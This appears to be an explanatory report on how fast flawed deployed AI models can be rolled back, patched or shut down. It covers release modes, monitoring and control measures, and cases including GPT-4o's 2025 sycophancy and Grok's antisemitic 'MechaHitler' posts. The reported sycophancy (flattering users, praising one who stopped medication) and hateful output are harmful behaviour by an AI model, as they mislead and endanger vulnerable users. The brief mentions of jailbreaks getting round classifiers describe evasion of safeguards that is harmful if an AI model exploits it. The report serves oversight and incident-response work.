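# How quickly a flawed deployed AI model can be withdrawn or patched

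## Release modes and the time a correction takes

AI developers test their models before releasing them, but some flaws come to light only once people are using the model. A chatbot may turn out to encourage users in dangerous beliefs, or somebody may find a wording that gets it to explain how to make a weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, will cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. Whether anyone can correct a deployed model before a flaw does harm depends partly on the flaw and partly on how the developer chose to release the model, a decision made much earlier and often for commercial reasons.

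### Who holds the weights

A modern AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, whether or not the developer still wants them to. The computing power needed varies a lot between models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the graphics processors for running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $200,000 or more, while a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 runs on a personal computer.

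Most people use a hosted model, which runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and never handle the weights. They send requests over the internet and get answers back. Other companies' software can send requests through an API (application programming interface), so a bank's help desk may run on a model that the bank has never had a copy of. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on extra data, such as a law firm's old contracts. It produces a new set of weights that may well inherit the flaws of the old one.

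*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks release options from fully closed to fully open, using releases from 2018 to 2022. It focuses on the trade-off that openness increases outside scrutiny but reduces control. To compare how quickly models can be corrected, it helps to sort releases instead by who has the weights and who must act to replace them.

| Release mode | Who holds the weights | Who must act to replace a flawed version |
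|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | The developer or its cloud supplier | The developer |
| API | The developer or its cloud supplier | The developer, and also the customer if its software names a fixed version |
| Reseller | Often the reseller, on its own platform | The reseller, once it knows of the flaw |
| Device | Every phone, car or toy with a copy | The manufacturer, then each device that installs the update |
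| Customer fine-tune | The host, or the customer if it trained its own copy | The customer, who has to retrain and test |
| Downloadable weights | Everyone who downloaded them | Each holder separately |

A reseller is a cloud or software company that offers another developer's model on its own platform. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. One model can be available in several modes at once, so its developer may have fixed a flaw in its own app while the same flaw is still live elsewhere.

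Most of a developer's power to correct a model comes from hosting it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) attributes the idea of "structured access" to Shevlane: a developer that offers its model only through a controlled interface can enforce rules of use, watch for abuse and revoke access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that when a hosted release starts with a few selected customers, the developer can update or decommission every running instance with little disruption. Abraham and Bucknall list parts of a hosted system that a provider can change without changing the model's weights: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), the classifiers that screen requests and answers, and the routing that decides which model gets which request. Such a change is a patch, while restoring an earlier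 version of the model is a rollback, as when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update of its model GPT-4o in 2025.

Users often don't need to do anything to receive a correction. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek has served several successive models under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. Software that calls that name gets the newest model automatically, so a new flaw can also reach everyone overnight.

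Hosts can roll out a fix to all users, but the developer of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. A model can also become open-weight by accident. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days.

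### Learning from deployment

One argument for optimism about AI risk is that nobody has to foresee every danger, because developers can release systems of gradually increasing ability, see what goes wrong, and repair it before the next, stronger system arrives. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and its *How we think about safety and alignment* presents learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. The company had some experience to draw on, having reported about two years after it opened its API in June 2020 that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most. But the argument assumes that developers can undo a deployment. If a flawed model keeps running after its developer has understood the flaw, the lesson protects only users of the next model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states this condition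 explicitly, pairing tests before release with monitoring, safeguards that can intervene and "the ability to pause or roll back when needed."

Meeting that condition may not be enough. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AI is improving exponentially, and that a developer who responds only to impacts it can already observe will respond too late. Some harms also cannot be made up for later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. However, *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that safety-critical fields stay safe by keeping open the ways to report errors, learn from them and recover, not by eliminating mistakes.

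How much a quick rollback helps depends on the flaw. If a chatbot flatters its users, the damage builds up over millions of conversations, and a quick rollback prevents most of it. If a model gives one capable person a workable design for a pathogen, a rollback an hour later can keep others from getting such a design, but that person still has it. OpenAI partly acknowledges this in its statement on safety and alignment, which says that some future models may be too risky for general release and that the company may limit them to trusted users or constrained settings.

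### Four parts of correction time

Correction time runs from the first sign of a flaw until the flawed version is out of use. It has four parts (detection, decision, preparation and reach), and the release mode affects some much more than others.

The detection stage lasts until the developer recognises that scattered complaints, odd logs or outside findings point to a real flaw. A host can monitor its model's inputs and outputs. Solaiman and colleagues note that models running on people's own machines are harder or impossible to monitor. The developer of a model with downloadable weights may therefore learn of a problem only from the news.

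Decision is the time it takes somebody with the authority to choose a response. Delay can be expensive when software fails quickly. In 2012 a trading glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) cites that case in arguing that some responses should be automatic. It also describes a hypothetical case in which a model starts misbehaving at one in the morning and an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five o'clock the security team has worked out that something has hijacked requests to the model. The chief executive is asleep, but the company's written plan allows the team leader to shut the model down without waiting for approval, and the team leader does so.

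Preparation means making the correction and testing it. A rollback can take very little time to prepare because the earlier version already exists and has been in service. Retraining takes far longer, and the developer then has to check that the repair has not introduced a new fault. The parts can overlap. For example, a developer may suspend access first and prepare the repair while nobody is using the model.

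Reach is the time a finished correction takes to arrive everywhere the flawed version runs. Release modes differ most in reach. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured it for API customers by searching the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software projects off models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these moves came after the shutdown date. Of those late moves, 27% came within a month of the shutdown and 55% within three months.

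Kim studied scheduled retirements, where customers had no special reason to hurry, and GitHub holds many half-abandoned projects. The coders who checked a sample classed only 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to software in production. An emergency notice about a dangerous flaw might well get a faster response. Still, the figures suggest that announcing a withdrawal prompts fairly few customers to switch, and that most act after the model is gone. A developer who wants to withdraw a flawed version quickly will probably have to switch it off before some customers are ready, breaking some of their software.

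### From limiting a few users to shutting down

That cost is one reason O'Brien and colleagues did not treat withdrawal as a single switch. Their paper, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is the origin of the framework for thinking about corrections to deployed models. They took its outline from incident response in cybersecurity and were writing about catastrophic risks, though most of their measures suit lesser flaws as well. They call the measures "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups:

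- **Limits on users.** The developer blocks particular people or groups, or cuts off everybody except an approved list. With such a list, an emergency service could keep its access while the general public loses it.
- **Limits on frequency.** The developer caps the number of prompts per hour, say, or the number of applications built on the model. This slows a harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced misinformation.
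- **Limits on capabilities or features.** These include filtering outputs, shortening the text a model can take into account at once, and withdrawing the option to fine-tune. Google's pause in February 2024 on images of people from its Gemini model, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites as an emergency response, belongs here.
- **Limits on use cases.** The developer forbids high-stakes applications, or stops the model from browsing the web and operating other software.
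- **Shutdown.** This ranges from taking the model off the market to cutting power to its servers, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review approves.

A developer can combine these measures, and a narrow one is easier to order at short notice than a total one. O'Brien and colleagues worried that shutting down a model would become harder as more products came to depend on it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been out long enough for many others to build on it.

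O'Brien and colleagues recommend doing most of the work before anything goes wrong, in a stage they call "preparation". (In the division of correction time above, the word covers only the making of a particular fix.) A developer should identify the dangers it expects and set thresholds that trigger a response. It needs a team to run the process and a written plan setting out who may decide what. It should agree with customers on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator, and write its right to restrict the model into their contracts. Partners who hold the weights should have to carry out its decisions. All of this requires the developer to keep control over access. O'Brien and colleagues say the framework does not apply to open-weight models, for which they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable.

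Developers have taken up this advice unevenly. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures to slow, suspend, retire or terminate access to a model, and found that four vendors offered them in part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's safety framework 25% for its policy on halting development and deployment. The framework mentions rollback and full removal from the market, but does not say precisely what would trigger a halt. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society where funding would help most. Incident-response playbooks ranked third, which suggests that respondents did not think they already had them.

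### Remaining exposure

Two corrections that both take "a month" can leave very different amounts of harm behind them. In one, nearly everyone gets the new version on the first day and a few stragglers follow; in the other nobody does until the thirtieth. A better measure is remaining exposure, the use that the flawed version still gets after the decision to correct it. Write u(t) for the number of uses the flawed version serves on day t after the decision. Then

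E = u(1) + u(2) + u(3) + …

and the sum runs until the last flawed copy is out of use.

In this hypothetical example, a model with one million uses a day is released in each of the six modes. In the hosted app, the developer replaces the flawed version evenly over 24 hours. That version's share of use falls steadily from 100% to zero, averaging one half, so it is used 500,000 times during the replacement.

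For a model that runs on users' devices, suppose that half of the remaining users install the update every 14 days. The share still on the old version after t days is 2^(−t/14). The area under that curve is 14/ln 2 (ln 2 ≈ 0.693), so the flawed version gets the equivalent of about 20 more days of use by everyone, or 20 million uses. After eight weeks, one user in sixteen still has the flawed version.

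Suppose a fifth of the downloaded copies of the weights are never replaced. Even if every other holder switched immediately, exposure would grow by 200,000 uses a day for as long as those copies run. It would pass the device total after about 100 days and reach 73 million uses in a year.

The table adds equally invented assumptions for the other modes.

| Release mode | Assumption | Remaining exposure |
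|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | Even rollback over 24 hours | 0.5 million uses |
| Reseller | The same rollback, begun three days late | 3.5 million |
| Device | Half of remaining users update every 14 days | About 20 million |
| API | Customers have fixed the version in their software; none moves before shutdown, 60 days later | 60 million |
| Customer fine-tune | The customer switches to a retrained model after 90 days | 90 million |
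| Downloadable weights | A fifth of copies never replaced | 200,000 more each day, without limit |

The API row shows 60 million uses, even though the model never leaves the developer's servers, because it assumes the version stays available for 60 days. That figure is realistic, since it is the minimum notice that Anthropic promises for retiring a publicly released model, according to Kim. Unlike in the device row, the developer can choose to shorten this period. Suspending the version on the first day would bring the 60 million uses close to zero, but customers' software would stop working.

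Exposure is the number of times the flawed model is used, and the harm from those uses depends on the flaw. If one answer in 100,000 hurts somebody, about five people are hurt before the hosted rollback is finished, and about 200 before the device update is. If a single bad answer is enough to cause a disaster, even half a day is a long time to leave the model in use.

The sum also counts only uses after the decision to correct the flaw. Suppose the developer takes ten days to notice the flaw and decide to act. In that time the model serves ten million uses, twenty times as many as during the hosted rollback that follows, so a developer that hosts its own model gains much more by noticing the flaw sooner than by speeding up the rollback. For the device maker, those ten days account for about a third of the total, and the rest comes from waiting for people to install the update.

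## Rolling a hosted model back to its previous version

A hosted model with a usable earlier version in storage is about the easiest to correct. OpenAI faced this case in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. Much of the flattery was merely silly, but the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update* (2025) reproduced a reply to a user who described stopping medication and setting out on a spiritual awakening. It began "I am so proud of you." ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

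### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Its release note, which BGR reprinted, mentioned only "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. On Friday a user wrote on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and said he would fix it, as The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here’s why* (2025) records.

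OpenAI spent the next two days watching usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage while the flawed model stayed in service. On Monday it began a rollback that took around 24 hours. On Tuesday 29 April Altman posted that all free users had the earlier version again and that he hoped paying users would get it later that day.

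The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the decision to revert was also made on Sunday. With that date, the correction time can be divided into stages, although OpenAI gave no clock times and the two middle rows are estimates.

| Part | Days | What OpenAI did | Rough length |
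|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Friday to Sunday | Monitored usage and complaints until the fault was clear | Two days |
| Decision | Sunday | Chose to restore the previous version | Less than a day |
| Preparation | Sunday night to Monday | Changed the system prompt and got the rollback ready | Less than a day |
| Reach | Monday to Tuesday | Moved free users, then paying users, to the earlier version | About 24 hours |

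About four days passed between the first complaints and the end of the rollback, and the rollback took one of them. It probably accounted for less than a quarter of the harm. If everyone had the flawed version from Friday evening to Monday evening, and OpenAI then moved users back at an even pace over 24 hours, the average user would have spent three days with the flawed model before the rollback and half a day during it. A rollback twice as fast would have saved the average user a quarter of a day, while a decision on Saturday instead of Sunday would have saved a whole day. The half-day estimate may be too high, because OpenAI started with free users, who almost certainly outnumber paying ones.

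Other companies' products that used the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" may have changed along with ChatGPT. Like DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", that name pointed to the newest model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Two days is fairly quick for detection. GPT-4o's flattery was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT and easy to share in screenshots. Detection was harder for Anthropic in August 2025, when bugs in the systems that run its Claude models, rather than in the weights, began to degrade some answers. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. The trouble first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*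 (2025). Once Anthropic knew where to look, it could act within hours. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that a bug also affected Claude Opus 3, and a chronology by FAUN.dev dates the rollback of a fault in that model to the same day.

Microsoft's records suggest that AI services rely more than other cloud services on people to notice faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at the company from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automatic monitors detected the rest. Engineers resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because the alert often included a link to instructions.

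Nearly half of the AI services in the study were still in development or preview, which may account for some of the gap. Most of the severe incidents were slowdowns or failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output. But monitors are most likely to miss bad output, because the server still returns an answer and reports no error.

### Why the tests did not stop the update

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by training a base model further. It first trains the model on examples of good answers. Then it has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Changing the balance between these signals changes how the model behaves.

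The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

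Combining the changes also limited OpenAI's options after release, because a single change cannot be removed from a finished model. To patch the update, OpenAI would have had to guess which change was to blame, train another version without it and test that version from the beginning. It could restore the old version without diagnosing the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an impromptu "war room" on the Monday the rollback began, in which teams tried to work out what had gone wrong. On 2 May, with the rollback finished, OpenAI was still calling its explanation an early assessment.

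Before launch, the update went through three kinds of checks that might have caught the problem. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches tested for sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the update. But the tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which is much the same thing as the new reward signal measured, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on them.

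Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, told OpenAI that this one "felt" slightly off. The company says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Employees went further, telling Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI knew of the testers' doubts and launched because the numbers were good. If the employees are right, the company knew about the problem early enough to postpone the launch instead of having to roll the model back.

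### How a rollback works

Rollback was software companies' normal response to a bad release well before chatbots. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes the practice at Google, where a team that reasonably suspects an error in a new release rolls back first and investigates afterwards. Hilton, a reliability engineer there, had seen teams release a quick fix instead of rolling back, only for it to fail or make the problem worse, because people write and test code badly with a manager standing over them. A quick fix also puts users on yet another version that has had little testing.

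A developer can roll back a hosted model only if it has kept the previous version. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and describes this as a low-cost step. Keeping old models available to users costs more, since the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models in service. A developer may therefore have the previous version's weights in storage but no servers running them.

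The operator then needs servers to run the old version. A popular service runs many copies of its model at once, each occupying one or more graphics processors (GPUs). If the new version is using all of them, there is no room for the old one. *Enhance deployment guardrails with inference component rolling updates for Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes this problem for customers who host models on its SageMaker service. In a traditional "blue/green" deployment, the operator builds a complete second set of servers, switches users over to it, and then shuts down the first set. In one example, a customer has ten copies of a model filling five large servers and needs five more just to make the change. Servers of this type are sometimes unavailable in the region where the customer needs them, and then the update fails.

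A rolling update needs less spare hardware because it replaces a few copies at a time. AWS gives a formula for the number of servers that a customer must be entitled to use:

servers = N + (Z × Y / X, rounded up)

Here N is the number of servers now running, X the number of GPUs in each, Y the number of GPUs that one copy of the model needs, and Z the number of copies replaced in each batch. With eight servers of four GPUs each and a model that needs one GPU per copy, replacing two copies at a time requires 8 + (2 × 1 / 4, rounded up) = 9 servers, while a blue/green deployment would need 16.

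Replacing a model in batches requires less spare hardware than replacing it all at once, but it takes longer. SageMaker lets an operator replace between 5% and 50% of the copies in each batch and wait up to an hour between batches. An operator who replaces 5% at a time and monitors each batch for 20 minutes will spend 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, on monitoring, plus the time it takes to start each copy. For rollbacks, AWS by default restores all of the old capacity at once, which is faster but requires room for two full sets of servers.

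The waits ensure that a new fault reaches only some users. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes a "canary" method, in which the operator sends a small portion of requests to the new servers, watches them for a set period, and moves the rest if nothing goes wrong. Even a version that was working the week before can need this care, because the software around a model can change in the meantime. Hilton gives the example of a release that adds a column to a database. If the operator then restores the old program, it has to work with a database that nobody has tested it on. According to The Decoder, the April update to GPT-4o also changed when and how ChatGPT saved memories, which might have called for similar care. OpenAI explained its 24 hours only in general terms, as the time it needed "to manage stability" and avoid causing new problems.

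Rollback is fastest when it comes early. While the operator is still monitoring the new servers, the old ones are also running, and the system can return to them automatically if an alarm goes off. If the monitoring period ends without an alarm, SageMaker shuts the old servers down, and a later rollback has to obtain servers again. The alarm in AWS's worked example goes off after more than five failed requests in five minutes. It would not go off for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, because a flattering answer still counts as a successful request. OpenAI needed two days to be sure of that fault, and an operator who wanted to be able to roll back instantly after two days would have to keep a second, mostly idle set of servers running all that time.

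AWS also describes how a rollback can fail. In its example, an operator updating a model on 30 full servers runs out of GPU capacity after four batches. SageMaker then tries to restore the old version, but this also needs capacity, and if there is still none, the rollback stops in a failed state. The existing servers can keep answering requests while the customer contacts AWS support. OpenAI's service is far larger than those in AWS's examples, so AWS's numbers illustrate the constraints but don't show how OpenAI spent its 24 hours.

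Chen and colleagues found the same pressures at Microsoft. Engineers there used a rollback in 15.2% of severe generative AI incidents and a code fix, which takes longer to write and test, in 7.6%. In 6.3% of cases they had to add servers, which could be slow. Generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 units of time to resolve, compared with 0.65 for incidents in other services. Microsoft does not allow publication of the actual hours. Developers can prepare by practising rollbacks. Hilton advised any team that had not rolled back for a few weeks to do so "just because", while the current release was healthy and a failure would be harmless.

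### What the rollback restored

OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version dated from late March, and there was good reason to suspect it had the same fault. Altman had complained on 27 April that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries took this to include the March one. eWeek also traced the problem to an update of 27 March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

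A rollback replaces the whole model, so it can remove improvements along with the flaw. If the latest update introduced the flaw, the previous version is the obvious one to restore. If the flaw built up over several updates, each further step back removes a bit more of it but also months of unrelated improvements, and someone has to decide how far back to go. OpenAI had to make that choice without a standard launch test for sycophancy, which could have measured how much the March version flattered people.

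Early outside evidence that the rollback had worked was thin. CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT after the rollback whether the reporter was a god. The chatbot offered to discuss the idea as a metaphor and added that there is no evidence that any human is an actual deity. This was a clear improvement on the updated model, which had told a user claiming to be both god and prophet, "That's incredibly powerful." But one sensible answer is weak evidence of how the model behaves in long conversations with people in distress. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed out in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had not run the right tests before launch, and asked what those tests would have shown.

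Hill and Valentino-DeVries give reasons to think the problem was older than the April update and outlasted it. Altman and other leaders had received a wave of strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. After the rollback, through the spring and summer, the chatbot went on agreeing with some users who were losing touch with reality. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions. (GPT-4o itself remained available to some users until its retirement, which OpenAI set for 13 February 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported.)

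How long the correction took therefore depends on how one defines the flaw. OpenAI removed the April version about four days after the first public complaints. But if the flaw is ChatGPT's tendency to tell vulnerable people what they want to hear, the first signs came in March and the default model did not improve substantially until August, more than four months later. The rollback was quick because it dealt only with the most recent and obvious part of the problem. It may even have reduced the pressure on OpenAI to fix the rest, since users stopped posting absurd screenshots once the worst version was gone.

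### What OpenAI promised to change

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, even based on testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, might let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before general release, and would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

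Nearly all of these changes were meant to find flaws earlier, and none would make a rollback faster. That was a reasonable priority given where the time went in April. An alpha phase would expose fewer people to an update while testers evaluated it, and fuller release notes would help users know what to look for. However, the list did not include a threshold at which OpenAI would automatically revert an update, so the next rollback would again depend on people agreeing that the problem was serious enough.

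There is some evidence that OpenAI followed through. Joanne Jang, then its head of model behaviour, said shortly after the rollback that the company was building new measures of sycophancy, according to VentureBeat (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such tests had already begun and that the April episode made it urgent. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. In October 2025, the advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

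The promise to block launches is harder to check from outside, because an update that OpenAI stopped on its testers' advice would not normally become public. The commercial pressure that had favoured the April update continued. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked from that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

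## Changing prompts and filters instead of the model

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night and began rolling back the model on Monday. It could change the prompt first because the prompt is text placed before the user's message, so nobody had to train a model or find servers for an old one. An operator can also correct a system without changing the model's weights by adjusting the classifiers that screen requests and answers, changing the tools the model may use, such as web search or an image generator, or sending requests to a different model.

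| Correction | What it acts on | How fast it can go live | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Instructions the model reads before each conversation | Hours | Tendencies in the weights, which other wording can bring out |
| New or retrained classifier | Requests and answers that pass through it | About a day for one narrow threat, weeks for a broad redesign | Anything it has not learned to recognise |
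| Feature switch | One tool or kind of output | Hours, once somebody decides | The fault itself, which comes back with the feature unless somebody repairs it |
| Rerouting | Requests that a classifier flags | As fast as the classifier, if a second model is already running | Risky requests that the classifier misses, and flaws in the second model |

### Grok's sixteen hours

A prompt edit can introduce a fault as quickly as it removes one. Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on Musk's social network X when users tag it. On Tuesday 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised late that Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement at length.

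xAI traced the trouble to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on the Monday, in software that feeds Grok its instructions. The update unintentionally added a set of instructions that xAI had retired. To find the harmful ones, the company ran ablations, tests that take out one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. Three lines stood out. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. Grok therefore took on the mood of whatever thread it joined, and in an extremist thread it wrote like an extremist.

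The retired instructions were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at about three on Tuesday afternoon. xAI had noticed the posts that morning, so it took at least three hours to switch the bot off. The company then deleted the added instructions, tested Grok on simulated copies of the threads that had triggered the posts, and published a new system prompt. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that xAI had also begun deleting the posts on Tuesday and said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

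xAI had also changed Grok's regular prompt over the preceding weekend, adding a line that told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) treated this line as the apparent cause and reported that the company removed it on Tuesday. The 16 hours in xAI's statement cover only the retired instructions, while the weekend line was in force for about two days. Because the two overlapped, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. They also could not have spotted the retired instructions beforehand. The programmer Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that a line xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts, which the company updated by hand.

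This was at least the third time that year that a change to Grok's instructions had gone wrong. In February an employee changed the prompt without asking anyone, and Grok stopped using sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, according to Fortune (2025). In May somebody made an unauthorised change at 3:15 a.m. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, and stopped within a few hours. An employee working alone could evidently change what Grok told everybody on X, though they could hardly have retrained and released a model overnight. Prompt edits need review and a trial on a few users, just as new models do, even though this slows them down.

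Deleting the instructions removed the trigger but did not change the model's weights. The computer scientist Talia Ringer said that a fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt tweaks "Band-Aids", according to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Ringer thought the posts came from an early release of the next model, Grok 4, whereas xAI later blamed only the instructions. But xAI's own account still implies a weakness in the model, since a few lines of text made Grok ignore its "core values".

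Grok 4 came out that week and soon needed a patch. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" posts. xAI changed the prompt, and by 15 July Willison (2025) had found a new instruction to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of earlier Groks. According to The Decoder, Grok 4's prompt still allowed "politically incorrect" statements, although xAI had removed that permission from Grok 3's prompt after the scandal. Because each product has its own prompt, developers must remember to edit all of them.

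Prompts also steer some behaviours better than others. The New York Times tested Grok on political questions and found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. The Decoder reported that most of the changes came from simple prompt edits, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. An operator who patches a fault by changing the prompt should therefore test the result on each topic.

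### Withdrawing one feature

When no single line of a prompt causes a fault, the operator can still remove the feature in which it appears, as Google did with Gemini in February 2024. Google had launched an image generator in its Gemini app about three weeks earlier, according to *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Users found that it gave historical figures the wrong race, and their examples went viral in the week of 19 February. Google paused images of people on Thursday 22 February, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports, but kept the rest of Gemini in service.

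Google then needed months to bring the feature back, whereas Grok was posting again within about a week, probably because the faults were in different places. Google blamed its tuning of the generator, which was meant to prevent the violent and sexual images of real people that earlier systems had made. Google could not undo this tuning by deleting a sentence from a prompt. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, according to Michigan Public (2024). These changes take time, but nobody was getting the faulty pictures while Google worked on them.

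Switching off a feature works only if the fault is confined to that feature. This suited the problem with Gemini's image generation, and xAI had a similar option for Grok's image editing in January 2026. It would not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery, which could appear in any conversation.

### Filters and a second model

A classifier lets the operator block some uses of an ability and allow others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it put classifiers in front of the model for cybersecurity, biology and a few other subjects. If one flags a request, the system reruns it on a less capable Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. OpenAI may likewise route suspicious cybersecurity prompts to less capable models. Rerouting disrupts users less than refusal because they usually still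 get an answer. It protects people only if the classifier detects the dangerous request and the second model can't fulfil it.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to fire even on some requests that it believes to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". A jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's safeguards, will often push only slightly past the boundary, and with a margin there it reaches nothing of much use to an attacker. The price is more false alarms. (A classifier that Anthropic retrained that June stopped one reported bypass in over 99% of cases but flagged more routine coding requests.)

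The margin for biology was at first so wide that Fable 5 answered almost no biology questions. Anthropic chose this over holding back the whole model for weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Narrowing the margin took several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still caught harmful requests and research that could serve either medicine or weapons. In Anthropic's tests, the new version rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests, which means most of the earlier reroutings were unnecessary if the new boundary is right.

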